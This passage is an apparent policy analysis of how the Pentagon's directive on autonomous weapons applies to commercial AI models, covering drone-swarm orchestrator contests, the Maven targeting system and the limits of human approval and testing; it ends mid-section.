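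The testing duties in section 3 of the directive apply whichever route a service uses, but DOT&E judges the results only for weapons under its oversight. If the launcher-hunting drone were a middle-tier project not on DOT&E's oversight list, the service that wanted it would run the trials and decide whether they provided sufficient confidence. The cuts could also weaken the rules on changes to fielded weapons. The services must still test such changes, but the directive relies on DOT&E to order the special tests of new operating states, and a small, overloaded staff will probably notice fewer of those states.

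Outsiders have also lost a way to check the results. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible for large collections of documents, but it is a less convincing reason to remove every report, including ones that had been public for years and that adversaries could easily have copied.

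### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has not announced a testing role for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in September that Hegseth wanted the command to "fuse procurement with operations" and to link troops with entrepreneurs so that they can adapt weapons quickly. The mission statement in the November memo that Vincent obtained refers to building and sustaining uncrewed systems rapidly, but not to testing them. The memo sets a December 31, 2026, deadline for discussing the command's purchasing powers with Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

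The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with "some test and evaluation authorities", according to a staffer quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*. The staffer did not specify which ones. If the command tested its own drones, troops who use them every day would discover failures sooner than testers at a distant range would. But the command would also buy the drones and be under pressure to field them fast, so it would have the same conflict of interest that led Congress to create an independent test office.

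Unless the pending update changes the directive's list of organizations that must perform the tests, the directive would not clearly require such a command to test a drone that it developed. The list consists of the military departments, the defense agencies and field activities, and one combatant command, Special Operations Command. Other combatant commanders only have to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing. Section 3 would still require someone to test the new command's drone.

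## What counts as a weapon system, and when a commercial model is part of one

The testing rules and the senior review apply to a commercial AI model only if the model is part of a weapon system. The directive relies on the DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms for the definition of "weapon system".

### The dictionary definition

*Weapons System*, a glossary page from NIST, the US government's standards agency, reproduces the dictionary's definition. A weapon system is at least one weapon plus "all related equipment, materials, services, personnel, and means of delivery and deployment" that are "required for self-sufficiency".

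Under the definition of a weapon system, an armed drone's system would include the warhead, aircraft, ground station, radio link and crew. The definition also includes "services", which matters for AI because companies often sell access to a model that runs in a distant data center, and a model does not have to be on board the drone to count as part of the weapon system.

The definition requires at least one weapon and includes other items only if they are required for self-sufficiency, a term the dictionary does not define. A very broad reading would make navigation satellites and fuel trucks part of thousands of weapon systems. If a crew could also fly a drone with a handheld controller, a very narrow reading would leave out the drone's main control console.

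On a more workable reading, equipment is part of a weapon system if it does part of the weapon's own job, in the form in which troops will use it. An autopilot is therefore part of the system even though a pilot can fly without it, while a weather forecast is not, even if the pilot needs one.

The directive relies on the dictionary, so an edit to the dictionary could change which systems the directive covers. The Congressional Research Service describes the duty to notify Congress as applying to changes to the directive itself.

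### What the directive excludes

Even a weapon system is outside the directive if it is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous. The text also lists seven exclusions. Four concern types of ordnance: unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, and unexploded ordnance. The other three matter more for AI models:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without people on board, however autonomous they are
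- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last of these adds little logically, since a policy on weapon systems would not cover anything else. In practice, it serves to reassure buyers of self-driving supply trucks or planning software that they do not need to follow the directive.

The directive requires officials who decide that a weapon is exempt from the senior review to document their finding, but it has no such rule for officials who decide that a piece of software is not part of a weapon system. That second decision can free the software from every requirement in the directive, yet it may leave no record.

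### The argument that commercial models fall outside

The directive covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A general-purpose model is not a weapon system, so training or buying one does not trigger the directive's requirements.

The claim about the directive's coverage is almost entirely right. A minor exception is that the Chief Digital and AI Officer must issue guidance on testable requirements for "AI-enabled systems", a phrase that is not limited to weapons. A model outside the directive can also still be subject to the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, which come from a separate 2020 memorandum.

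A general-purpose model is not a weapon system by itself, but like a jet engine or a thermal camera, it can become part of one when engineers install it. The directive does not cover a harmless product on its own, but it can cover that product as part of a weapon system.

The conclusion about training holds for the work AI companies do before any weapon is involved, especially since the directive does not bind companies, but not for all later training. For example, a drone program that retrains a commercial model on pictures of enemy missile launchers is developing part of a weapon.

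The directive applies to the acquisition of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so licensing a commercial model for office use doesn't trigger it. If a program office buys the same model for a drone's targeting computer, however, the purchase is part of acquiring the drone. The services must also conduct legal reviews when they modify one of these weapons, so adding a commercial model to an existing armed drone could require a review even if the department had bought the model years earlier for something else.

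### The argument that commercial models can come inside

The opposing argument also starts from the definition, under which a weapon system includes the related equipment and services it needs. The directive regulates "AI capabilities in" autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, wherever those capabilities come from, so a commercial model that performs some of such a system's functions is subject to those rules.

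The directive has no exemption for commercial products, and its testing rules apply however the department acquires the weapon. Its list of possible causes of failure includes enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain", so the drafters were evidently thinking of parts bought from outside suppliers.

It is less clear when an AI capability is part of a weapon system. In 2022, Gregory Allen of CSIS raised a related question about the F-35 program, which then cost more than $8.5 billion a year. He asked whether the whole program would be building "AI-enabled" weapons if it used machine learning to improve one of the fighter's many sensors.

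The 2023 version still does not define "AI capabilities", but it makes Allen's question less pressing. Testers must verify that "the AI is robust", so they can focus the AI-specific tests on the sensor's software without treating the whole aircraft as an AI project.

The functions that the directive regulates are the best guide to what being "in" a weapon system means. The directive has rules on how a weapon selects and engages targets, stays within its limits, and exchanges information with an operator. Before development, senior officials must consider the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic". That check would be nearly useless if moving the logic to a server took it out of the weapon system. A model that performs one of these functions for an identifiable weapon is therefore best treated as part of it, wherever the model runs.

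Under this argument, the directive does not cover every copy of the model. If the Army used the same model in a drone and in a personnel office, only the copy in the drone would need the directive's tests. The drone would not necessarily need the senior review, which depends mainly on who or what selects the targets.

### Five uses of a commercial model

The table shows how both arguments apply to five hypothetical uses. "Basic duties" are those that apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, mainly testing, appropriate human judgment and legal review.

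| Use of the model | Argument for outside | Argument for inside | Duties under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting staff papers | No weapon depends on it | None that is convincing | None |
| Turning spoken orders into commands for an armed drone swarm | It only translates | It is the weapon's interface | Basic duties, plus senior review if the swarm selects its own targets |
| Choosing targets from a class on board an armed drone | The company built it for general use | It does the weapon's most important job | Basic duties and senior review, unless an exemption applies |
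| Running cyber operations | The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities | A cyberattack can do serious damage | None |
| Finding targets from an unarmed scout for a separate armed drone | The scout carries no weapon | The armed drone cannot find targets without it | Basic duties for the armed drone if an operator selects the target; probably basic duties and senior review for the pair if nobody does |

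### Drafting staff papers

A chatbot that summarizes reports or drafts a budget memo is outside the directive even if its user works in a weapons office. Some contracts also fall largely outside it. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a one-year, $200 million contract that OpenAI received in June 2025 for military healthcare, program data analysis and cyber defense.

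The answer would not change if the chatbot drafted the order for an attack. The order could contain a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong grid reference, but officers would read it and give their own instructions to the crews. The case is harder to decide if the software recommends the targets, and harder still if its output goes directly to a weapon.

### Turning spoken orders into commands for an armed swarm

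A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, according to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS. The Pentagon wants one person to be able to direct a group of drones by talking to them.

Suppose an operator watching a video feed says, "Attack the two trucks beside the bridge." A language model turns the sentence into coordinates, assigns a drone to each truck and sends the commands.

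The directive's rules for the "human-machine interface" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons apply to this model because it is a large part of that interface. It must be readily understandable, give clear feedback and go through testing with the rest of the weapon, even if it makes no military decisions.

This makes sense because a translation mistake can change who gets killed, even if the model has no authority to choose targets. If the model took "beside the bridge" to mean anywhere within 200 meters, the drones might attack a third truck that the operator didn't mean to include.

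Such a mistake would not make the swarm autonomous under the directive, because its designers intended it to attack only what the operator selected. The wording of the order matters more, because an operator who says "Attack those two trucks" has selected the individual targets, while "Attack any truck that crosses the bridge tonight" leaves the selection to the drones. A swarm designed to carry out the second order would need the senior review unless it qualified for an exemption.

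The same interface could therefore accept both kinds of order. To avoid the senior review, the program would have to design the interface either to reject the second kind or to ask the operator to pick individual vehicles. Telling operators not to give such orders would be much weaker protection, especially if the software had a working mode for carrying them out.

### The Pentagon's 2026 swarm contest

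The Pentagon is developing software of this kind through a contest. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (January 2026) announced up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for uncrewed vehicles. The unit is running the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work.

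Earlier military swarms were much less autonomous. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) describes one Navy project that used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple maneuvers and another that relied on choreographed movements. The new software has to coordinate vehicles that come from different manufacturers and can make some decisions themselves.

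The contest's guidance includes sample orders, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. One is for five craft to take up a formation, and another is for vehicles to hold their position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

Everyday military language can easily blur the directive's categories. The second order, for example, does not specify what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses the line. They might alert the operator, who can still select the target, or attack whatever crosses, which means selecting the target themselves.

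Some vehicles in the contest may be unarmed, and the directive would not cover an orchestrator that directs only those. But the software is supposed to work with any vehicle, so the directive could begin to apply when someone connects the first armed drone. The Pentagon clearly expects the software to direct armed vehicles. Michael Dodd, then the Defense Innovation Unit's acting deputy director, said the contest would produce a "human-machine interaction layer" that directly affects the systems' lethality. The Decoder reports that the later phases of the five-phase contest include acquiring and engaging targets.

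The contest guidance quoted by Breaking Defense requires companies to give operators a realistic picture of communications and autonomous behavior, "preventing false assumptions of control". This resembles the directive's rule that a weapon must give transparent feedback on its status.

The software must also work when jamming or terrain interrupts its connection to the operator. Breaking Defense describes the goal as an AI that adapts its plan without stopping to ask for new instructions. This could conflict with the directive if companies let the software change too much of its plan on its own. The directive allows a swarm to find a new route around an obstacle, but an orchestrator that extended the search area by itself would break the rule on staying within the commander's limits.

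### What the companies offered to do

The companies set different limits on the use of their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are reportedly working on the entire project, according to The Decoder.

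NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* describes a proposal that falls between those two. Anthropic offered to use Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate the drone fleet, but not for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. A person could monitor the system and stop it. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that the company did not win. Google was selected but withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

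These limits matter for the senior review, but the directive may still cover a model that has them. A model that only translates orders for armed drones is still part of their interface. Even Anthropic's broader plan could fall within the semi-autonomous category, because software may decide which drone attacks which target, and when, once an operator has selected the targets. The promise that a person could stop the system matters less to that classification, since people can also stop operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

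A company's limits also apply only to its own component. If OpenAI's model passed an order to another company's software and that software selected the targets, the swarm would be autonomous. The Decoder reports that several defense officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and not control what drones do. Under that restriction, the models would not select targets, but the whole weapon could still be autonomous if other software did.

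### How far the contest has gone

The contest does not need the senior review while it remains research and prototyping. The directive's design and testing rules can apply before that review, once companies are developing the software for an armed drone.

The software may move quickly from prototype to use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said successful companies would "move immediately into follow-on contracts" so that the department could field the software at scale. If the software lets armed drones select targets, the program will need time for the review before troops use it.

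Companies had to be ready to begin testing within 10 days of selection, and the guidance called for increasingly complex stages over about six months. The contest was still unfinished on November 19, ten months after the launch. That day the department announced that the program had advanced and that it would publish results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the leading designs leave target selection to operators.

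A separate Pentagon experiment on January 8 shows that short public descriptions are not enough to settle this. In the test, called Swarm Forge, one lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion, the defense company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets.

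Auterion's account describes a semi-autonomous weapon. The narrator's account could describe an autonomous one, although by "identify" the narrator might mean only that the leader recognized tanks the operator had already chosen. Auterion's account is more specific and probably the better guide to what happened in this test.

### Choosing targets from a class on board

Suppose an armed drone carries a commercial vision model. An operator tells the drone to search a valley and attack any air-defense radar, and the model determines which objects qualify. There is almost no argument for excluding the model from the weapon system, because it is on board the drone and performs the drone's most important function.

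The drone is autonomous because air-defense radars are a class of targets, so it would need the senior review unless an exemption applied. The officials would review the drone with the model installed, not the company's general product. This would be true even if millions of people used the same model to sort photographs.

The duties continue when the company releases a new version. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require the weapon to be tested again. An update that is routine for the company's other customers could therefore be a significant change to a weapon. If the new version substantially changed the drone's algorithms and took the drone beyond what officials had approved, the drone would also need another senior review.

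### Running cyber operations

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover an AI agent that breaks into enemy computers, even if the agent chooses which computers to attack on its own. Without the exclusion, officials might have to treat such an agent as an autonomous weapon, because the directive covers some non-kinetic force.

In 2022, Allen described cyber weapons as exempt from the senior review and mentioned them alongside missile defenses. A missile-defense system that is exempt from the review must still meet the directive's rules on testing and human judgment, but those rules do not apply to cyber capabilities at all.

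The difference can produce odd results when the military wants to disable an enemy radar. An autonomous jammer, which attacks the radar with radio signals, may be exempt from senior review but must still go through the directive's testing. If an AI agent disables the same radar with malicious code, the directive requires neither review nor testing.

The exclusion also depends on the kind of capability, regardless of the harm it could do. The directive would not require anyone to test whether an AI agent for cyber operations could accidentally spread from a military network to a hospital's. The law of war and other military rules would still apply to the agent. But if the department wants such agents to meet the directive's standards, it will have to remove the exclusion or write equivalent rules elsewhere.

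### An unarmed scout and a separate armed drone

In the hardest case, an unarmed scout drone uses a commercial model to find enemy vehicles and sends their coordinates to an armed drone, which flies there and attacks.

If an operator examines the scout's report and selects a vehicle, the armed drone is semi-autonomous and the directive's basic requirements apply to it. The scout is an unarmed platform that supplies information, so its model is probably outside the directive, though a bad report could still mislead the operator.

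Without the operator, the scout's coordinates would go straight to the armed drone. Neither drone seems to be an autonomous weapon on its own, because the armed drone attacks targets that the unarmed scout selects. A program office could try to avoid the senior review by dividing one autonomous weapon into two machines.

The dictionary definition is a good reason to reject this. An armed drone that waits for another machine to find its targets is not self-sufficient without that machine. Together they are a combination of a weapon and the equipment it needs, which selects and engages targets without an operator.

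The exclusion for unarmed platforms does not defeat this argument. A Patriot battery's radar has no missiles on its own vehicle, but it is plainly part of the Patriot weapon system. The exclusion makes sense for a scout that works independently, but much less for one whose output directly controls an attack.

The case is less certain if the scout serves a large network. Fifty scouts might send targets to whichever of a hundred armed drones is closest. No single scout would be necessary, because another could take its place. But the armed drones would still need some machine to find their targets, so it would be more sensible to consider what the network does than whether each part is indispensable.

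Responsibility for reviewing a network like this could also be unclear. If the Army owned the scout and the Navy owned the armed drone, each could accurately say that it had not bought an autonomous weapon. The directive partly addresses this by requiring combatant commanders to get approval before using or modifying weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions. A commander who connected the two drones and removed the operator would probably need that approval, even if neither service had expected the drones to be connected.

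"Probably" is necessary because the directive does not expressly cover weapons assembled from separate platforms. Someone who wanted to avoid the review could argue that the exclusion for unarmed platforms should be read literally.

### Treating the software chain as a weapon system

Bondar and Mande proposed in July 2026 that the department close this gap by changing the definition of an autonomous weapon system. They want it to include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether inside a munition or as software that commands one. The software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and decides when to strike could then itself be a weapon system.

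They argue that this follows from the directive's definition, which depends on who selects and engages targets, because software can do that from outside the drone. They also cite NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered the update, because it treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. The memorandum supports testing and monitoring this software, but the department could do both without calling it a weapon.

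The proposal would replace a debatable interpretation with a clear rule for the scout and the armed drone. It would also suit an orchestrator that commands many kinds of drones, because officials could examine the shared software directly instead of re-examining it as a component of each weapon.

The problem with the proposal is its breadth. Bondar and Mande write that the directive would apply to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than their definition. Software that recommends a target to an officer or sends ammunition to an artillery battery can lead to a kill without engaging anything itself. The phrase would also cover some cyber agents unless the department kept the cyber exclusion.

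The proposal could also greatly increase the work of testing and review, though Bondar and Mande do not estimate by how much. They want the American software to work with any drone that the military approves, and they report that Ukraine fields around 400 types. If an American orchestrator commanded that many types and received an update every month, there would be 4,800 combinations of drone and software version each year. Testers could check many of these automatically, and most updates would not need a new senior review, but someone would have to decide which ones did.

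Allen suggests that officials approve the process for retraining and testing a model instead of approving every new version. This would matter more for an orchestrator than for a single drone because many weapons would depend on the orchestrator.

The proposed definition is in some tension with the rest of the paper. Bondar and Mande want the United States to build this software quickly and warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", but bringing the software clearly within the directive could slow that work. To reduce the conflict, they would have troops experiment with the software in training and exercises, which do not count as fielding, and would build evaluation into it from the start.

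The department could solve most of the problem with a narrower change, specifying that software or a sensor is part of a weapon system when it selects targets that the weapon will attack without an operator selecting them. This would cover the scout that directly controls an armed drone and an orchestrator that chooses targets for a swarm, but not the staff chatbot or the ammunition planner. The Geneva draft takes a similar approach by referring to "functionally integrated" components, and the department could adopt such a rule in the pending update.

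## AI that recommends targets but fires nothing

The directive is hardest to apply to decision-support software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve, while a separate weapon carries out the attack. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its troops, at first mainly to sort through drone video that it had too few analysts to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current software, partly from unpublished Palantir documents. An attack planned in Maven goes through roughly these steps:

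1. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each potential target.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. For a chosen target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could attack it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
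5. The user picks one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Drones or satellites film the result so that the user can assess the damage.

People decide at steps 3 and 5, but the software has already narrowed their options by marking only some objects and ranking the ways to attack.

Maven lets far fewer people do this work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. Every regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

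### What Claude does in Maven

A language model such as Claude lets Maven's users ask questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts develop courses of action. For example, an officer might ask which vehicles seen near a port in the past week move only at night, then ask for ways to attack them.

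Named officials and executives have confirmed part of this. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that its products "are integrated with Anthropic". Under Secretary Emil Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI. CSIS identifies Claude as the model that provided Maven's language functions up to that point.

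Officials have said less about the war in Iran. On March 11, 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

The more specific claims about Claude come from unnamed sources. On March 4 the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with Maven, reported that Maven, with Claude built in, found and prioritized 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a summary by the news site OODA Loop. The Post also reported that the software suggested targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and evaluated the strikes afterward, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Just Security's *Civilian Protection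 in the Age of Military AI* says the Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

These accounts of Iran describe Maven and Claude together, so they do not show which did what. Maven could detect objects and match them with weapons before Palantir added Claude, so the coordinates probably came from Maven's older parts. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also disputes the common assumption that Claude was the main driver of American targeting. A Defense Department official quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) said only that the military "might" have generative AI rank lists of targets, with people vetting the results.

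US forces almost certainly used Maven in Iran, and Claude was part of Maven. Claude plausibly helped rank targets for real strikes, but no named official appears to have confirmed this. The Pentagon has since moved to drop Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, and CSIS found it unclear which company's model would replace Claude in Maven.

### Why Maven probably falls outside the directive

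The directive covers only weapon systems, and Maven is probably not part of one. A destroyer can fire a cruise missile at coordinates from Maven, another computer or a paper map, so the missile does not need Maven to work. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways reach the same conclusion about software that analyzes intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

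The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon begins with "a weapon system" and lists what such a weapon may do without becoming autonomous, including identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritizing selected ones. Maven does similar work, and its users can order a strike without leaving the program, which is an argument for including it. But performing the listed functions does not by itself make software a weapon. If it did, software that analyzes spy satellite pictures could be a weapon too.

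Whether the directive's basic duties apply to a model can therefore depend on where the military installs it. Suppose a vision model marks possible missile launchers in drone video, and a person picks one to attack. The duties apply if the model is part of an armed drone's control station, but not if it runs in Maven and an officer sends a jet to bomb the launcher. The jet's bomb would need testing if it counted as a semi-autonomous weapon, but those tests would show whether it hits the chosen coordinates, not whether there is a launcher there.

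Errors made before anyone fires can send even a perfectly accurate missile to the wrong target, as a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, showed on February 28, 2026. A US cruise missile killed more than 170 people, by Klare's account. According to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school.

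It is unclear whether AI contributed. According to Klare's summary of the assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. But officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime".

Even if the Pentagon treated Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, Maven would not need the senior review, because a person selects the targets. Being outside the directive therefore mainly exempts Maven from the rules on testing, interfaces and training.

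### Is human approval enough?

Pentagon leaders argue that people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026). A defense official told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". On this view, a list of proposed targets is advice, and commanders have always had to act on imperfect advice. Watson (2026) notes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that military procedures already require several layers of review and authorization before anyone uses a weapon.

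Software could also leave people more time to think. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and about 3% analyzing it.

Critics reply that the important choices may come before an officer approves a target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software shapes the decision before a person sees it. An officer who approves 95 of 100 proposed targets does not see the thousands of objects that the software left out, and may not know the confidence threshold for including one. If someone lowers that threshold, hundreds more targets might appear on the list. The person who sets it could therefore have more influence over what the military attacks than the officer who approves each strike. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute calls this earlier stage "arguably the most consequential point of human intervention".

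AI can also replace people who used to check each other's work. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. An AI system may weigh the same factors, but it is almost impossible to find out how it reached its answer.

Speed makes these problems worse. According to *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026), Israeli soldiers in Gaza reportedly had as little as 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. There appear to be no public figures for how long American officers took in Iran. The first day's 1,000 targets work out to about one every 86 seconds, and the average over the first 38 days was about 340 targets a day. These rates don't show how long officers had for each decision, because many teams work at once and planners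 usually prepare deliberate strikes one to four days ahead.

A team of 20 that does the work of 2,000 has 1% as much staff time for each target. If the larger team spent 3% of its time on analysis, the smaller one would have at most a third as much analysis time per target, even if it spent all its time on analysis. This estimate is rough because Cukor's percentages were not about these two teams. But it suggests that the military uses much of the time it saves to cut staff or strike more targets rather than to examine each target more closely.

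Less human analysis might be acceptable if the software were accurate enough. Suppose it proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes would approve five wrong targets, while hurried reviewers who catch 20% would approve 40. If the software made half as many mistakes, the hurried reviewers would still approve 20. The Pentagon would have to measure both the software's errors and how many of them people catch at the speed of a real operation to know whether a faster process is safer.

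Shoker and Dorsey call for tests of this kind, which would cover the model, its data, the operators and the command structure together. They argue that a model's results on a fixed benchmark are a poor guide to how it will perform when officers have seconds to judge each of thousands of proposals. Automation bias is another reason to measure how people respond to the software instead of assuming they will correct its errors.

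Human approval makes someone responsible for the attack, but it does not show that the software works. The directive requires tests of semi-autonomous weapons even though an operator selects every target. Similarly, human approval does not justify testing Maven's target recognition less thoroughly than a drone's, though it is a good reason to exempt Maven from the senior review.

Software design can also make approval more than a formality. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes several ideas from Eli Talbert. The software could hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment, and require the analyst to write a one-sentence reason. One person would find the target and another would authorize the attack. These steps would slow targeting a little but make it easier to tell whether the analyst had thought about the target or only accepted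 the software's answer.

### Other rules that apply to decision support

#### The law of war

The law of war applies to every attack, however the military found the target. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. Shoker and Dorsey argue that better technology can raise the standard for precautions by making more of them feasible.

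But a lawyer can check a proposed strike without anyone having reviewed the software that proposed it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want legal reviews to be mandatory for decision-support systems. The directive already requires them for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon has also cut staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Shoker and Dorsey. The department says the center developed a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an Army exercise. That figure does not measure whether the assistant made validation more accurate.

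#### The 2026 targeting doctrine

Targeting doctrine guides commanders and their staffs through choosing, approving and assessing targets. The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported on them in June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report. A human operator starts each action under existing procedures, but under the new doctrine AI would start some steps while a person supervises.

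Wondrasek quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and concludes that it can no longer be assumed that a human always pulls the trigger. This conclusion goes further than the quoted words, because an "action" could be as minor as sending a drone to look again at a vehicle. A defense official also told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

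The doctrine could not authorize anyone to bypass the directive, which would probably still cover AI that selected targets and launched weapons without an operator. The reported passages do not include a requirement to test software that only makes recommendations.

#### The AI Ethical Principles

The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles come closest to filling the gap, because they cover the department's AI in general, not just weapons. The reliability principle calls for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. The governability principle calls for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

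However, the principles do not set a standard for the tests, name an official who must approve the software, or specify what happens if the software fails them. When the department adopted the principles, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman told Fortune (2020) that she worried they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", and that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations.

#### The rescinded national security framework

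President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 came with an AI framework for national security agencies. The framework prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no comparable framework. NSPM-11 still calls for testing in general terms, but it gives agencies less detailed instructions on how to do it.

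#### How these rules compare with the directive

| Rule | Does it require tests of the software? | Must named officials approve the software? |
|---|---|---|
| The directive, if the software is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Yes, in realistic conditions and against countermeasures | Only as part of a weapon that needs the senior review |
| Law of war | No specific tests | No, but commanders are responsible for each attack |
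| 2026 targeting doctrine | None reported | None reported |
| AI Ethical Principles | Yes, but without a set standard | No |
| National Security Memorandum 25 framework | No longer in force | No longer in force |

Maven may still go through tests under the Pentagon's ordinary rules for buying software, especially now that it is a program of record. But those rules don't automatically impose the directive's requirements on human judgment, countermeasures and unintended engagements.

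Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to close the gap by extending the directive to decision support, as a House committee has also proposed. They would make a specific person accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets, require software to keep readable records of its reasoning, and have operators carefully review every such target at each stage. Such careful review would be difficult at 340 targets a day. Unless the military added staff or slowed its attacks, operators might rush more approvals, which the rule is meant to prevent.

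## Whether a foundation model can be tested to the directive's standard

A foundation model in a covered weapon would have to pass the same kinds of tests as any other AI. But the testing rules work best for software with one job, a few distinct modes and training data that testers can inspect, and commercial foundation models rarely fit that description.

A model with a narrow job could probably still meet the standard, but one that interprets broad orders and chooses targets probably could not with current methods. The voice interface for an armed swarm, which turns orders such as "Attack the two trucks beside the bridge" into commands for the drones, is closer to the narrow case.

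### Defined uses and open-ended inputs

The directive's AI principles call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. For the voice interface, the definition of use could list the commands the model may issue, the drones it may direct and the languages operators will speak. "Support for combat operations" would be too vague, because testers could not tell which tasks to test.

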